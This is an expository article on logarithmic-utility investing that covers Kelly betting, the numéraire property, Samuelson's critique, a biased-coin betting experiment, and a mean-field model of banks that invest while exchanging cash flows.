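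These portfolios assume an investor who knows exactly how returns behave, pays nothing to trade, and can borrow without limit. The numbers are also sensitive to how they are calculated. In the case where Campbell and colleagues have an exact solution, they show that a plausible but incorrect way of converting quarterly estimates to continuous time cuts the average stock holding for γ = 10 from 174% to 32%. *Return predictability and intertemporal asset allocation* (Engsted and Pedersen, 2008) corrects a known small-sample bias in a similar model with bonds from *A Multivariate Model of Strategic Asset Allocation* (Campbell, Chan and Viceira, 2001). The correction greatly reduces the hedging demand for bonds for investors with intermediate risk aversion.

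In a tougher test, where investors had to estimate everything from past data, *Long-Term Strategic Asset Allocation* finds that hedging would have made almost no difference. A long-term investor following the full dynamic strategy and a short-term investor looking only one period ahead both benefited from predictability, and their results were nearly identical. The short-term investor needs to forecast only the next return. Hedging also requires forecasts of the variables that predict later returns, and errors in those forecasts eliminated the benefit of hedging.

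*Dynamic Factor Models with Forward-Looking Views* (2025) finds that strategies that plan over the whole horizon offer a better trade-off between risk and return than a myopic strategy, even when only the myopic one uses extra forecasts of the market. But this is a comparison within a model, and it doesn't answer the objection about forecasting errors. Hedging demand can be very large in theory and still be worth little to someone with a few decades of data, though a log investor loses nothing by ignoring it in either case.

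### A proof from state prices

Another proof of the log result applies to a complete market, where an investor can arrange any pattern of payoffs by trading. Every possible outcome then has a price today, and the investor can decide how much wealth to buy in each one. This proof does not begin by splitting time into separate terms.

For example, with the asset that returns +20% or −10%, a claim to $1 after a rise costs $1/3 today and a claim to $1 after a fall costs $2/3. At these prices, the asset's payoff of $1.20 or $0.90 costs exactly $1. Dividing each price by the outcome's probability of ½ gives the state-price density H, which is 2/3 after a rise and 4/3 after a fall. Wealth after a fall is therefore expensive relative to its probability.

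A log investor's best final wealth is initial wealth divided by H. For an investor who starts with $100, that is $150 after a rise and $75 after a fall. A holding of 250% produces both amounts.

In general, an investor with initial wealth x₀ can afford any final wealth X_T for which E[H_T X_T] is no more than x₀. To maximise E[log X_T], the investor equates the marginal utility of wealth in each outcome, 1/X_T, with its price per unit of probability, H_T, times a constant. The budget determines the constant, and the result is

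X_T = x₀/H_T.

We can use the inequality log z ≤ z − 1 to check that no other affordable final wealth gives higher expected log utility. Let z be the ratio of any other affordable final wealth to x₀/H_T. Then z equals H_T times that wealth, divided by x₀. Because that wealth is affordable, the expected value of z is at most 1, so the expected value of log z is at most zero.

To find the portfolio, we need wealth at earlier dates. In a complete market, H_tX_t is today's expectation of H_TX_T. For the log investor H_TX_T is always x₀, so X_t = x₀/H_t at every date, and no forecast of the market is needed to calculate it. With one stock and no interest, Itô's formula gives

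dX/X = (μ_t/σ_t)² dt + (μ_t/σ_t) dW.

Comparing this with the wealth equation, dX/X = π_t(μ_t dt + σ_t dW), we again have π_t = μ_t/σ_t².

For power utility, the same steps make final wealth X_T proportional to H_T^(−1/γ), so H_TX_T is proportional to H_T^(1−1/γ), which is constant only if γ = 1. Otherwise, its expectation at time t depends on how μ and σ may behave later, and the investor has to hold stock so that wealth responds to changes in that expectation.

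In *An Explicit Formula for Optimal Portfolios in Complete Wiener Driven Markets*, Lindensjö (2018) shows that the best portfolio for any standard utility function is the log investor's portfolio plus a correction for how HX responds to each new shock. The correction is zero for log utility. For power utility with μ and σ known in advance, it is (1−γ)/γ times the log portfolio, so the total is the Merton fraction. If μ and σ are random, the correction usually has no such simple expression.

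The log result does not require complete markets. Completeness shortens the proof, but maximising each date's term separately does not use it. *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* (2008) shows that the inequality argument also holds in a much wider class of markets, including ones where prices jump. A portfolio is best for a log investor, in a relative sense, exactly when the expected ratio of every other portfolio's wealth to that portfolio's wealth is at most 1. The relative comparison uses the expected log of the ratio between two portfolios' wealth, which can still make sense when expected log wealth is infinite.

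### When the expected return is unknown

All of this assumes that the investor can observe μ_t. In reality they see only prices and perhaps other people's forecasts, and have to estimate it. Let m_t be the expected value of μ_t given everything the investor knows at time t. The investor must choose π_t from the same information, so E[π_tμ_t] equals E[π_t m_t], and the quantity to maximise at each date becomes π_t m_t − π_t²σ_t²/2. The best fraction is

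π_t = m_t/σ_t².

The log investor treats the estimate as if it were the true value, a rule known as certainty equivalence. *Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization in a Market with Gaussian Drift* (2014) applies this rule to an investor who learns from both stock prices and expert opinions, and *Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization for Multivariate Stock Returns* (2016) extends it to several stocks. *Optimal portfolio with unobservable market parameters and certainty equivalence principle* (2015) confirms that the right estimate is the one with the smallest expected squared error given the investor's prior beliefs.

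Uncertainty about a stock's expected return does not by itself make a log investor more cautious, but it does lower their expected growth rate compared with knowing the true value. Suppose the expected return on the example stock is either 3% or 13%, with equal probability. The investor's estimate is 8%, so they begin with 200% in stock and an expected growth rate of 8% a year. Someone who knew the true value would average 11.1%. The gap equals the variance of the estimation error divided by 2σ², and it narrows as the investor learns.

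Learning does affect power investors. The estimate m_t becomes a variable in their value function, and it tends to rise after good returns, since these are evidence of a high μ. This resembles the example of the bonus after a rise, where an investor with γ = 3 cut their holding from 80% to 56%. Learning therefore tends to lower the stock holdings of investors with γ above 1, while the pattern Campbell and Viceira found raises them. *Non-linear filtering and optimal investment under partial information for stochastic volatility models* (2014) derives the extra term for power utility and cites a proof by Kuwana that certainty equivalence holds only for log utility. *Portfolio Optimization with Interacting Fast and Slow Latent Drift Factors* (2026) separates myopic from hedging demand in a market where two unobserved factors, one fast and one slow, influence expected returns.

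Whether the log investor should still be called myopic is disputed. Feldman (1992), in *Logarithmic Preferences, Myopic Decisions, and Incomplete Information*, argues that log preferences are not myopic when the investor cannot observe some variables that drive the economy. Which preferences count as myopic depends on how one describes the flow of information. The log investor's choice depends only on current values if the description uses the estimate m_t, but not if it uses the true μ_t, because two investors facing the same μ_t may have seen different price histories and hold different portfolios.

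Feldman proposes a broader definition, "generalized myopia", which does not depend on the description. When information is incomplete, the logarithm is the only smooth concave utility function that can satisfy this definition, and only if the information structure meets certain restrictions.

The disagreement is more about the word "myopic" than the portfolio, since nobody disputes the rule π_t = m_t/σ_t² in the models above. The rule is myopic as defined here because it does not depend on the horizon or later opportunities. But the investor still needs past prices and a model of how μ changes to calculate m_t, since old returns are less informative if μ changes quickly.

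The rule also requires that what the investor learns does not depend on what they hold. This is reasonable for a listed stock, whose price anyone can follow, but may not be for a private business that reveals its accounts only to its owners. Buying a small stake in such a business would improve the investor's later estimates. Today's choice would then affect the later terms in the sum, so even a log investor would have a reason to look ahead.

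## Kelly betting and the fastest-growing portfolio

Logarithmic utility describes an investor's attitude to risk. Gamblers reached the log investor's portfolio without using utility, by asking how to make a stake grow as fast as possible. The argument comes from John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who was studying communication channels rather than investment.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. If the wire has no errors, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money each time. Suppose instead the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, (2q)^N times the starting amount after N bets, but the first error leaves the gambler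 with nothing.

A gambler who always bets the same fraction f multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Over many bets the share of wins approaches q, by the law of large numbers, so log wealth grows per bet at the rate

G(f) = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative q/(1 + f) − p/(1 − f) to zero gives Kelly's rule,

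f = q − p = 2q − 1.

If q = 0.6, the gambler should bet 20% of current wealth each time, and log wealth grows by about 2.0% per bet. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $25 and makes 300 such bets.

| Fraction bet | Log growth per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 1.5% | $2,087 | $977 million |
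| 40% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |

The average keeps rising with the size of the bet because it depends on a few very lucky runs. The median peaks at a bet size of 20%. Above about 39%, the growth rate is negative, and a gambler who keeps playing will eventually lose almost everything, even though every bet is favourable.

Kelly also solved the problem for any number of outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should spread all their wealth over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. With a 60% chance of heads, this means betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails. At even money the two bets partly cancel, leaving $1.20 per dollar after heads and $0.80 after tails, the same as a 20% bet on heads. The split doesn't depend on the odds. If a winning dollar on heads returned $3 and one on tails returned $1.50, the gambler would still split the money 60:40.

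The highest growth rate, measured with logarithms to base 2, is 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p. This is Claude Shannon's formula for the rate at which the wire transmits information. At q = 0.6 it is 0.029 bits per game. Kelly wanted to show that Shannon's rate had a meaning outside the theory of codes. The mathematician Edward Thorp recalls that Shannon introduced him to Kelly's paper in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out how to count cards at blackjack, and Thorp used Kelly's rule at the tables.

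The Kelly gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at every bet, just as a log investor does. But Kelly denied that this had anything to do with how the gambler values money. The logarithm appears because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. These add up in dollars instead of compounding, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected payoff.

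### From coin tosses to stocks

Kelly's rule becomes μ/σ² when the bets are small and frequent. Suppose that over a short time h a stock rises or falls by σ√h, and that it rises with probability

q = ½ + ½(μ/σ)√h.

The expected return over that time is (2q − 1)σ√h = μh, and the variance is close to σ²h. Someone with a fraction π of their wealth in the stock gains or loses πσ√h of their total wealth, which is an even-money bet of size f = πσ√h. Kelly's rule sets f equal to 2q − 1, or (μ/σ)√h. Dividing by σ√h gives π = μ/σ².

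For the example stock, with one bet per trading day, the daily move is 1.26% and the chance of a rise is 51.26%. Under Kelly's rule, the investor risks 2.53% of wealth each day. Each dollar of stock puts 1.26 cents at risk, so the investor holds two dollars of stock for every dollar of wealth, which is the same 200% that a log investor holds.

### The growth curve and fractional Kelly

The growth rate of log wealth, πμ − π²σ²/2, is a parabola in π. If the investor holds c times the Kelly fraction, growth is 2c − c² times its maximum and volatility is c times that of the Kelly portfolio. Holding half the Kelly fraction, which gamblers call half Kelly, therefore keeps three quarters of the growth at half the volatility.

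The risk of a large loss falls even faster. If log wealth has drift m and volatility s, the chance that it ever falls a below its starting level is e^(−2ma/s²). The chance that wealth ever falls to half its starting level is therefore (½)^(2/c − 1).

| Multiple of Kelly fraction | Stock holding | Growth of log wealth | Volatility | Chance of ever losing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 3.5% | 10% | 0.8% |
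| 0.5 | 100% | 6% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 200% | 8% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 300% | 6% | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 400% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Going from half Kelly to full Kelly adds 2 points of growth and quadruples the chance of ever losing half the investor's starting wealth. Going beyond full Kelly adds risk and reduces growth, so no power-utility investor with γ of 1 or more would do it.

An investor who overestimates the expected return can hold too much stock by accident. If the investor expects 8% a year but the stock really returns 4%, the intended full Kelly holding of 200% gives no growth. A holding of 100%, intended as half Kelly, gives growth of 2% a year, the highest rate possible with this stock.

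In the continuous-time model, half Kelly is also exactly the Merton fraction for γ = 2. The two are close for the coin, where an investor with γ = 2 would bet 10.1% and a half-Kelly bettor would bet 10%.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. With full Kelly, the median gambler finished with $17,269, and 166 gamblers multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 failed to finish ahead and the worst result was $18. With half Kelly, the median was $8,043, only one gambler multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, 46 failed to finish ahead, and the worst result was $145.

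### What happens in the long run

Kelly proved that a gambler who uses his rule will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the fraction.

When a gambler faces the same favourable game repeatedly, no strategy reaches a distant target sooner on average than the log-optimal one. Breiman proved this in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), under a technical condition on the payoffs, and the result covers rival strategies that react to past results. The extra time a rival needs is the total expected log growth it gives up over all bets, divided by the log-optimal growth per bet. A gambler who skips one bet and otherwise copies the log-optimal strategy therefore takes one bet longer on average. One who always bets 10% on the coin gives up some growth every time,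 so the delay grows without limit as the target rises. To reach ten times the initial stake, a gambler who bets the log-optimal 20% needs between 114 and 124 bets on average, while the 10% bettor needs at least 153.

Breiman also showed that if the rival's total sacrifice of expected growth is infinite, the ratio of the rival's wealth to log-optimal wealth almost surely tends to zero as the number of bets grows. For the coin, he considered a gambler who wants the best chance of reaching some target within a fixed number of tosses. The optimal strategy for this differs from Kelly's, but its advantage shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows.

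### The numéraire property

Much of this follows from the condition on wealth ratios mentioned after the state-price proof. Let S* be the final wealth of a log-optimal investor and S that of any rival, with both starting from $1. Then

E[S/S*] ≤ 1.

This is the numéraire property. (A numéraire is a unit of account, and here everyone's wealth is measured in units of log-optimal wealth.) Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, give a short proof. Put a small part λ of the initial dollar in an account that copies the rival, and the rest in a log-optimal account. The total at the end is (1 − λ)S* + λS. Since this is also something the investor could have done, its expected log cannot exceed that of S*, and so

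E log[1 + λ(S/S* − 1)] ≤ 0.

For small λ the left side is approximately λ(E[S/S*] − 1). Dividing by λ and letting it shrink to zero gives the result. (Bell and Cover first cap the ratio at a large number, so that they can take the limit safely.)

With the coin, a rival who bets a fraction f has 1 + f after heads and 1 − f after tails, while the Kelly bettor has 1.2 and 0.8. The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is 0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8, which equals 1 for every f. A rival who bets everything has higher expected wealth than the Kelly bettor, but the extra money comes after heads, when the Kelly bettor is also richer, so it adds less to the ratio.

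*Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) uses this property to remove Breiman's assumption that every round is the same. The investor chooses among stocks without borrowing, and at the start of each period maximises the expected log return given everything known so far. Returns can follow any pattern. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-optimal wealth is nonnegative and has mean at most 1, so it exceeds e^(εn) with probability at most e^(−εn). For any positive ε, these probabilities have a finite sum over all periods n, so a rival with the same information can have e^(εn) times the log-optimal wealth in only finitely many periods. The rival's long-run growth rate therefore cannot be higher. The log-optimal strategy is myopic because it looks only one period ahead.

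They also show that the growth rate converges to a constant if the market is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time and can be learned from a single long history. In other markets the log-optimal investor still keeps up with every rival, but the growth rate may never converge.

It also follows that a rival has at most a 1/k chance of ever having k times as much as the log-optimal investor. If the rival holds cash, the Kelly investor therefore has at most a 50% chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth. In continuous time the chance is exactly 50%, as the table of Kelly multiples shows.

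### A contest between two investors

Despite the numéraire property, the log-optimal investor can be likely to trail a rival after one round. The rival can copy the log-optimal portfolio and then stake the proceeds on a fair gamble, with a 99% chance of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing 99%. The rival ends up ahead 99% of the time.

Bell and Cover (1980), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, therefore let both investors gamble. Each starts with $1 and wants only to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange the dollar for a random amount that averages no more than $1. The best strategy is to exchange it for an amount U that is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2, then invest U in the log-optimal portfolio.

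To see why, suppose the opponent exchanges the dollar for W and invests it so that the final amount is WS. The opponent wins or ties if U is no more than WS/S*. Since U is uniform between 0 and 2, the probability of this for given values of W, S and S* is at most half of WS/S*. The average of WS/S* is at most 1 by the numéraire property, so the opponent's overall chance of winning or tying is at most ½, even in a single round.

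The 1988 paper extends the result to contests with any number of periods and any payoff that increases with the ratio of the two fortunes. The opening gamble depends on the payoff, but the portfolio is always log-optimal. Bell and Cover concluded that good short-term and long-term performance do not conflict. Their contest rewards only relative wealth, so an investor who also cares about absolute wealth may want a different portfolio.

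### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson did not dispute that someone who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly end up ahead in a long enough game. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson attacked the further belief that such a strategy also maximises expected utility, or comes close to it, for investors in general. (The geometric mean of the growth factors is e^G, so maximising it is the same as maximising expected log growth. For the coin it is 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or 1.0203.)

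The coin shows how large the difference can be. An investor with γ = 2 maximises the expected value of −1/X. For each Kelly bet, the expected value of one over the growth factor is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so expected utility stays the same however many bets the investor makes. To this investor, keeping the original $25 is just as good as making 300 Kelly bets on a very favourable coin. The table gives the sure amount that different investors value equally with the 300 bets.

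| Risk aversion γ | Best fraction to bet | Value of 300 bets at the best fraction | Value of 300 Kelly bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | $3.2 million | $194,000 |
| 1 (log utility) | 20% | $10,504 | $10,504 |
| 2 | 10.1% | $526 | $25 |
| 3 | 6.7% | $191 | $0.05 |

An investor with γ = 3 would pay almost all of the $25 to avoid having to follow Kelly's rule. Yet after 300 bets the Kelly bettor has an 81% chance of being ahead of someone who bets 10%, and this chance approaches 100% as the number of bets grows.

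The two facts are compatible because a power investor cares how bad the rare outcomes are as well as how rare they are. If only 150 of the 300 tosses are heads, the Kelly bettor has about five cents left. Results that bad or worse occur only about 3 times in 10,000, but for γ = 2 they account for more than half of the expected value of 1/X. Playing longer does not help, for the same reason that a longer horizon does not justify holding more stock. An investor with γ = 2 considers a 200% holding of the example stock no better than cash over any horizon.

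Kelly recognized part of this when he wrote that if the game stopped after N bets, the choice would depend on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. He then assumed a game that never ends. Samuelson was still arguing the point decades later in Institutional Investor, where he called it "a stupid desideratum to seek the greatest probability of winning the biggest random lottery."

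A full Kelly investor may also need a very long time to be confident of outperforming. In the running example, the chance of being ahead of a half Kelly investor is only 69% after 25 years and takes about 270 years to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the same point about business ventures and undiversified speculative investments. It also finds that when risk is low, the log strategy can come close to dominating after a moderate number of plays.

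### Replies to Samuelson

Defenders of the Kelly rule mostly accept the mathematical objections to it. Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson about the rule, agrees that it maximises expected utility only for log investors. He also agrees that a long series of good bets can still end in heavy losses, and illustrates this with the gambler who turned $1,000 into $18. He argues that Kelly and half Kelly strategies are still useful in practice if investors understand these risks, and notes that Samuelson seemed to think, in his letters, that half Kelly fitted the data better.

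Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that one portfolio does better than another in the long run if its wealth almost surely overtakes the other's and stays ahead forever. Markowitz added that this does not tell an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon which portfolio to hold.

Others argue that growth is a better goal than utility. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, says that Kelly's and Breiman's theorems clearly distinguish log utility from other utilities as a guide to portfolio choice. Algoet and Cover point out that utility functions are difficult to assess and that many investors may prefer a more objective criterion. This is a fair practical point, particularly for a fund manager with thousands of clients. But choosing the fastest growth still means accepting the log investor's attitude to losses, so a client with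 γ = 3 would be right to object.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* gives a more recent version of the argument, based on averages over time. It argues that Bernoulli's logarithm works because it turns an average over many imaginary gamblers into the growth rate that one gambler experiences over time. This explains why the expected wealth of $266 billion in the first table matters little to someone who can play only once. The argument does not answer Samuelson, because the investors in his examples maximise expected utility rather than expected wealth, and expected utility already gives little weight to the enormous gains.

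*Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) goes further, crediting Cover with showing that Kelly betting is the uniquely optimal way to invest, in part because it minimises the risk of ruin. If ruin means losing most of one's money, betting half the Kelly amount is safer. Cover was more measured in *Universal Portfolios* (1991), which calls Samuelson's work a "spirited defense of utility theory" and then sets aside both approaches. Its strategy needs no assumptions about probabilities and, in the long run, grows as fast as the best constant mix of stocks chosen with hindsight.

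### An experiment with a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. Their 61 subjects were mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms. Each received $25 and had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 tosses, to bet any part of it on heads or tails at even money. The instructions stated the 60% probability in bold. Subjects kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250, but learned of this cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

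In simulations, 95% of players who always bet a fixed fraction between 10% and 20% reached the maximum, but only 21% of the subjects did. Another 28% went bust, and a third finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for the simple strategies.

The average bet was 15% of the player's money, which would have been an excellent choice if the players had stuck to it, but they bet too little and then too much. Some doubled their bets after losing, and 18 staked everything on a single toss. Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Those who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Three quarters of those who answered the question said they believed the coin was biased as described, so the bets on tails were not simply due to doubt about the instructions.

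Players could have good reasons to bet something other than 20%. Haghani and Dewey point out that most people are more risk-averse than a log investor, that their subjects had money besides the $25, and that the maximum payout changes the best strategy. Even players who always bet 40%, which gives a slightly negative growth rate, would have reached the maximum about 70% of the time. But none of these reasons justifies betting on tails, or risking everything when betting 15% each time was almost sure to earn the full $250.

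Only five subjects had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly. Haghani and Dewey found no mention of it in the finance syllabuses of five leading US business schools, and wondered whether Samuelson's criticism was the reason. If so, students drew the wrong lesson from that criticism, because Samuelson's power investors would also bet a constant fraction on heads every time. Those with γ between 1 and 2 would bet 10% to 20%, the range in which almost everyone reaches the maximum.

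People may do better when they learn about gambles by experience. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, subjects' choices came close to log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and close to linear utility when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. Kelly drew the same distinction between a gambler who reinvests his winnings and one who may bet only a dollar a week.

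## Banks with log utility that exchange cash flows

The log investors considered so far keep all their gains and bear all their losses. Banks lend to one another, and a bank that runs short can draw on others that have plenty, so each bank passes on part of every gain and other banks cover part of every loss. In the model of Maheshwari and Sarantsev, a bank with log utility should still invest exactly as if these flows did not exist. Their model builds on an earlier one in which banks lend to one another but do not invest.

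### Lending without investment

Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, describe N banks by the logarithms of their cash reserves, Y₁ to Y_N. Each log reserve follows

dY_i = c(Ȳ − Y_i) dt + α_i dt + σ dW_i,

where Ȳ is the average over all banks. The first term is the flow between banks. If the flow rate c is 1 and a bank's log reserve is 0.1 below the average, flows raise it at a rate of 0.1 a year. The bank also borrows from a central bank at a rate α_i, which is negative when it lends. The size of the noise, σ, is fixed.

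Each bank chooses α_i to make the expected total of

½α_i² − qα_i(Ȳ − Y_i) + (ε/2)(Ȳ − Y_i)²

over the whole period as small as possible, with a further penalty for any gap from the average at the end. The first term makes borrowing and lending costly. The second rewards a bank for borrowing when it is below the average and lending when it is above, and the third penalises any gap.

In the Nash equilibrium, each bank borrows in proportion to its gap from the average. In the mean-field limit α_i is (q + η)(Ȳ − Y_i), where η solves

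η′ = 2(c + q)η + η² − (ε − q²).

With c = 1, q = 1, ε = 2 and a distant horizon, η is about 0.24 most of the time. The banks then behave as if the flow rate were 2.24 instead of 1. Measured in logs, the total that some banks borrow from the central bank equals the total that others lend to it, so Carmona and colleagues call the central bank a clearing house.

These banks cannot ignore one another. The cost function penalises the gap between each bank and the average, so each bank must know the average to decide how much to borrow.

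The flows stabilise individual banks but not the system as a whole. The flows cancel when we average the equation over all banks, so Ȳ moves in the same way at every flow rate. Carmona and colleagues simulated ten banks for one year with σ = 1, counting a bank as in default if its log reserve fell from 0 to −0.7. Without flows, each bank has about a 48% chance of defaulting. With a flow rate of 10, usually none default. But the average has a 3% chance of falling to −0.7 whatever the flow rate, and when it does, strong flows pull almost every bank into default, which they call "flocking to default".

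Common noise makes such an event much more likely. If the shocks to any two banks have a correlation of 0.25, their formula gives a 22% chance that the average of ten banks reaches the default level. Adding more banks never brings the chance below 16%, whereas with independent shocks it soon becomes negligible.

The model has an exact solution because its dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic. Researchers still use it. *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation* (2026) tests a numerical method against that solution. *Linear-quadratic optimal control for non-exchangeable mean-field SDEs and applications to systemic risk* (2025) extends the model to banks that differ from one another and lend at different rates to different partners.

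### Adding investment and borrowing

Maheshwari and Sarantsev keep the flows but replace the choice of α_i with a choice of portfolio. Bank i has its own risky portfolio, with expected return μ_i and volatility σ_i, and the returns of different banks may be correlated. Each bank earns nothing on cash and can borrow from outside the banking system at an interest rate r set by the central bank.

A bank with risky fraction π_i pays interest on π_i − 1 when this is positive. Before flows, its log wealth therefore drifts at the rate

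h_i(π_i) = π_iμ_i − π_i²σ_i²/2 − r max(π_i − 1, 0).

With flows, log wealth follows

dY_i = h_i(π_i) dt + π_iσ_i dW_i + (1/N) Σ_j c_ij(Y_j − Y_i) dt.

Here c_ij is the flow rate between banks i and j. It may differ from pair to pair and change over time, but Maheshwari and Sarantsev assume it is the same in both directions, so c_ij = c_ji. If every pair has the same rate c, the last term is c(Ȳ − Y_i), as in the original model. Each bank maximises its expected log wealth at the final date, E[Y_i(T)].

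The problem is harder now because a bank controls its own volatility. In the original model, the value function is quadratic in the bank's gap from the average, and its curvature determines how much noise hurts the bank. This does not complicate the bank's decision because the bank cannot change the noise. Here the bank changes the noise through its choice of π_i, so any curvature would affect that choice.

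### Why the flows drop out

Let V(t, y₁, …, y_N) be the highest expected final log wealth that bank i can attain when the banks' log wealths at time t are y₁ to y_N. The other banks have already chosen their strategies. The HJB equation is

0 = V_t + max over π_i of { Σ_j [h_j(π_j) + (1/N) Σ_k c_jk(y_k − y_j)] ∂V/∂y_j + ½ Σ_j Σ_k π_jπ_k a_jk ∂²V/∂y_j∂y_k },

where a_jk is the covariance between the returns of banks j and k. At the final date, V is just y_i.

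Since V ends as a linear function, Maheshwari and Sarantsev guess that it is always linear:

V = g_i0(t) + Σ_j g_ij(t) y_j.

All the second derivatives are then zero, so the covariances disappear from the equation and correlation between portfolios has no effect on the bank's choice. The only remaining term that contains π_i is g_ii h_i(π_i). As long as g_ii is positive, the bank should maximise h_i(π_i), its own growth rate before flows. h_i does not depend on the flow rates, the horizon or any bank's wealth.

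We still need the weights g_ij, both to complete the solution and to check that g_ii is positive. The weight g_ij measures how much bank i's expected final log wealth rises when bank j's log wealth rises today. To find it, we collect the terms in the HJB equation that contain y_j. Higher log wealth at bank j increases the flow to every other bank k, which is worth g_ik to bank i, and reduces bank j's own log wealth, which is worth g_ij. With c_jk = c_kj, this gives

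g_ij′ + (1/N) Σ_k c_jk(g_ik − g_ij) = 0,

where g_ij(T) is 1 if j = i and 0 otherwise.

Maheshwari and Sarantsev's equation at this point appears to have a wrong index in both the preprint and the published article, with g_ik where the last g_ij should be. As printed, its two sums cancel when flow rates are symmetric, so the weights never change. Bank i would then gain nothing from another bank's gains, even though part of them flows to bank i. The choice of index does not affect the best portfolio, because g_ii is positive in either case.

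If a token follows a random walk that starts at bank i and jumps from bank j to bank k at the rate c_jk/N, then g_ij(t) is the probability that the token is at bank j after a time T − t. The weights therefore lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight g_ii is positive because the token always has some chance of not moving.

If every pair of banks has the same constant flow rate c, the weights are

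g_ii = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) e^(−c(T−t)) and g_ij = (1/N)(1 − e^(−c(T−t))) for j ≠ i.

With ten banks and c = 0.5, a bank's weight on its own log wealth is 0.65 one year before the final date, 0.17 five years before and 0.11 ten years before. An extra 1% of wealth ten years before the final date therefore adds only about 0.11% to the bank's own expected final wealth in log terms, and nearly as much to every other bank's.

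The bank still invests the same way, because the flows reduce the benefit of every portfolio by the same proportion. A proportional tax on growth would also leave the fastest-growing portfolio unchanged. If finding good investments took effort, a bank that kept only a tenth of the benefit would have reason to try less hard, but in this model choosing the best portfolio takes none.

Maheshwari and Sarantsev complete the proof by applying Itô's formula to V. On average, V stays constant or falls under any bounded strategy for bank i, and it stays constant under the proposed strategy. Therefore, no bounded strategy yields a higher expected final log wealth than the proposed one.

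The result holds whatever fractions the other banks invest, provided they do not adjust them in response to bank i. If a rival cut its investment whenever bank i grew rich, bank i would have to take this into account. But a bank that maximises its own growth rate has no reason to react this way, so the banks' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

### Both the utility and the flows are linear

The proof depends on the form of the flows as well as on log utility. A log bank cares only about the expected value of Y_i. Because the flows are linear in log wealth, the expected flow depends only on expected log wealths. The expected values therefore form a system of their own, and solving it gives

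E[Y_i(T)] = Σ_j g_ij(0) Y_j(0) + E[∫ Σ_j g_ij(t) h_j(π_j) dt].

Bank i controls only the term with h_i. As in the single-investor problem, today's choice does not change the terms for later dates.

Suppose the flows were not linear, and other banks rescued a bank only when its log wealth fell below some level. The expected flow would then depend on the chance of reaching that level, which depends on the bank's volatility. Even a bank with log utility would have to consider the flows when choosing its portfolio.

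Without log utility, a bank cannot ignore the flows even if they are linear. The flows change the spread of Y_i(T), which matters to a power investor. Maheshwari and Sarantsev could not find the best portfolio for CRRA utility, even in the mean-field limit.

### Borrowing at interest

Maximising h_i differs from the earlier log problem only because the bank pays interest on loans and earns none on cash. Below π = 1, raising the risky fraction slightly adds μ − πσ² to the growth rate per unit. Above π = 1 it adds μ − r − πσ², because the bank has to borrow. The best risky fraction is therefore

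- (μ − r)/σ² if r is below μ − σ², in which case the bank borrows;
- 1 if μ − σ² is between 0 and r, in which case the bank invests exactly its own wealth;
- μ/σ² if μ is below σ², in which case the bank keeps some cash.

For the example stock, with μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, the threshold μ − σ² is 4%.

| Interest rate r | Risky fraction | Growth of log wealth before flows | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
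| 0% | 200% | 8% | 40% |
| 1% | 175% | 7.1% | 35% |
| 2% | 150% | 6.5% | 30% |
| 3% | 125% | 6.1% | 25% |
| 4% or more | 100% | 6% | 20% |

Above 4%, a further rise in the interest rate has no effect because the bank no longer borrows and would lose growth by moving into cash. If the expected return were only 3%, the bank would hold 75% at any interest rate.

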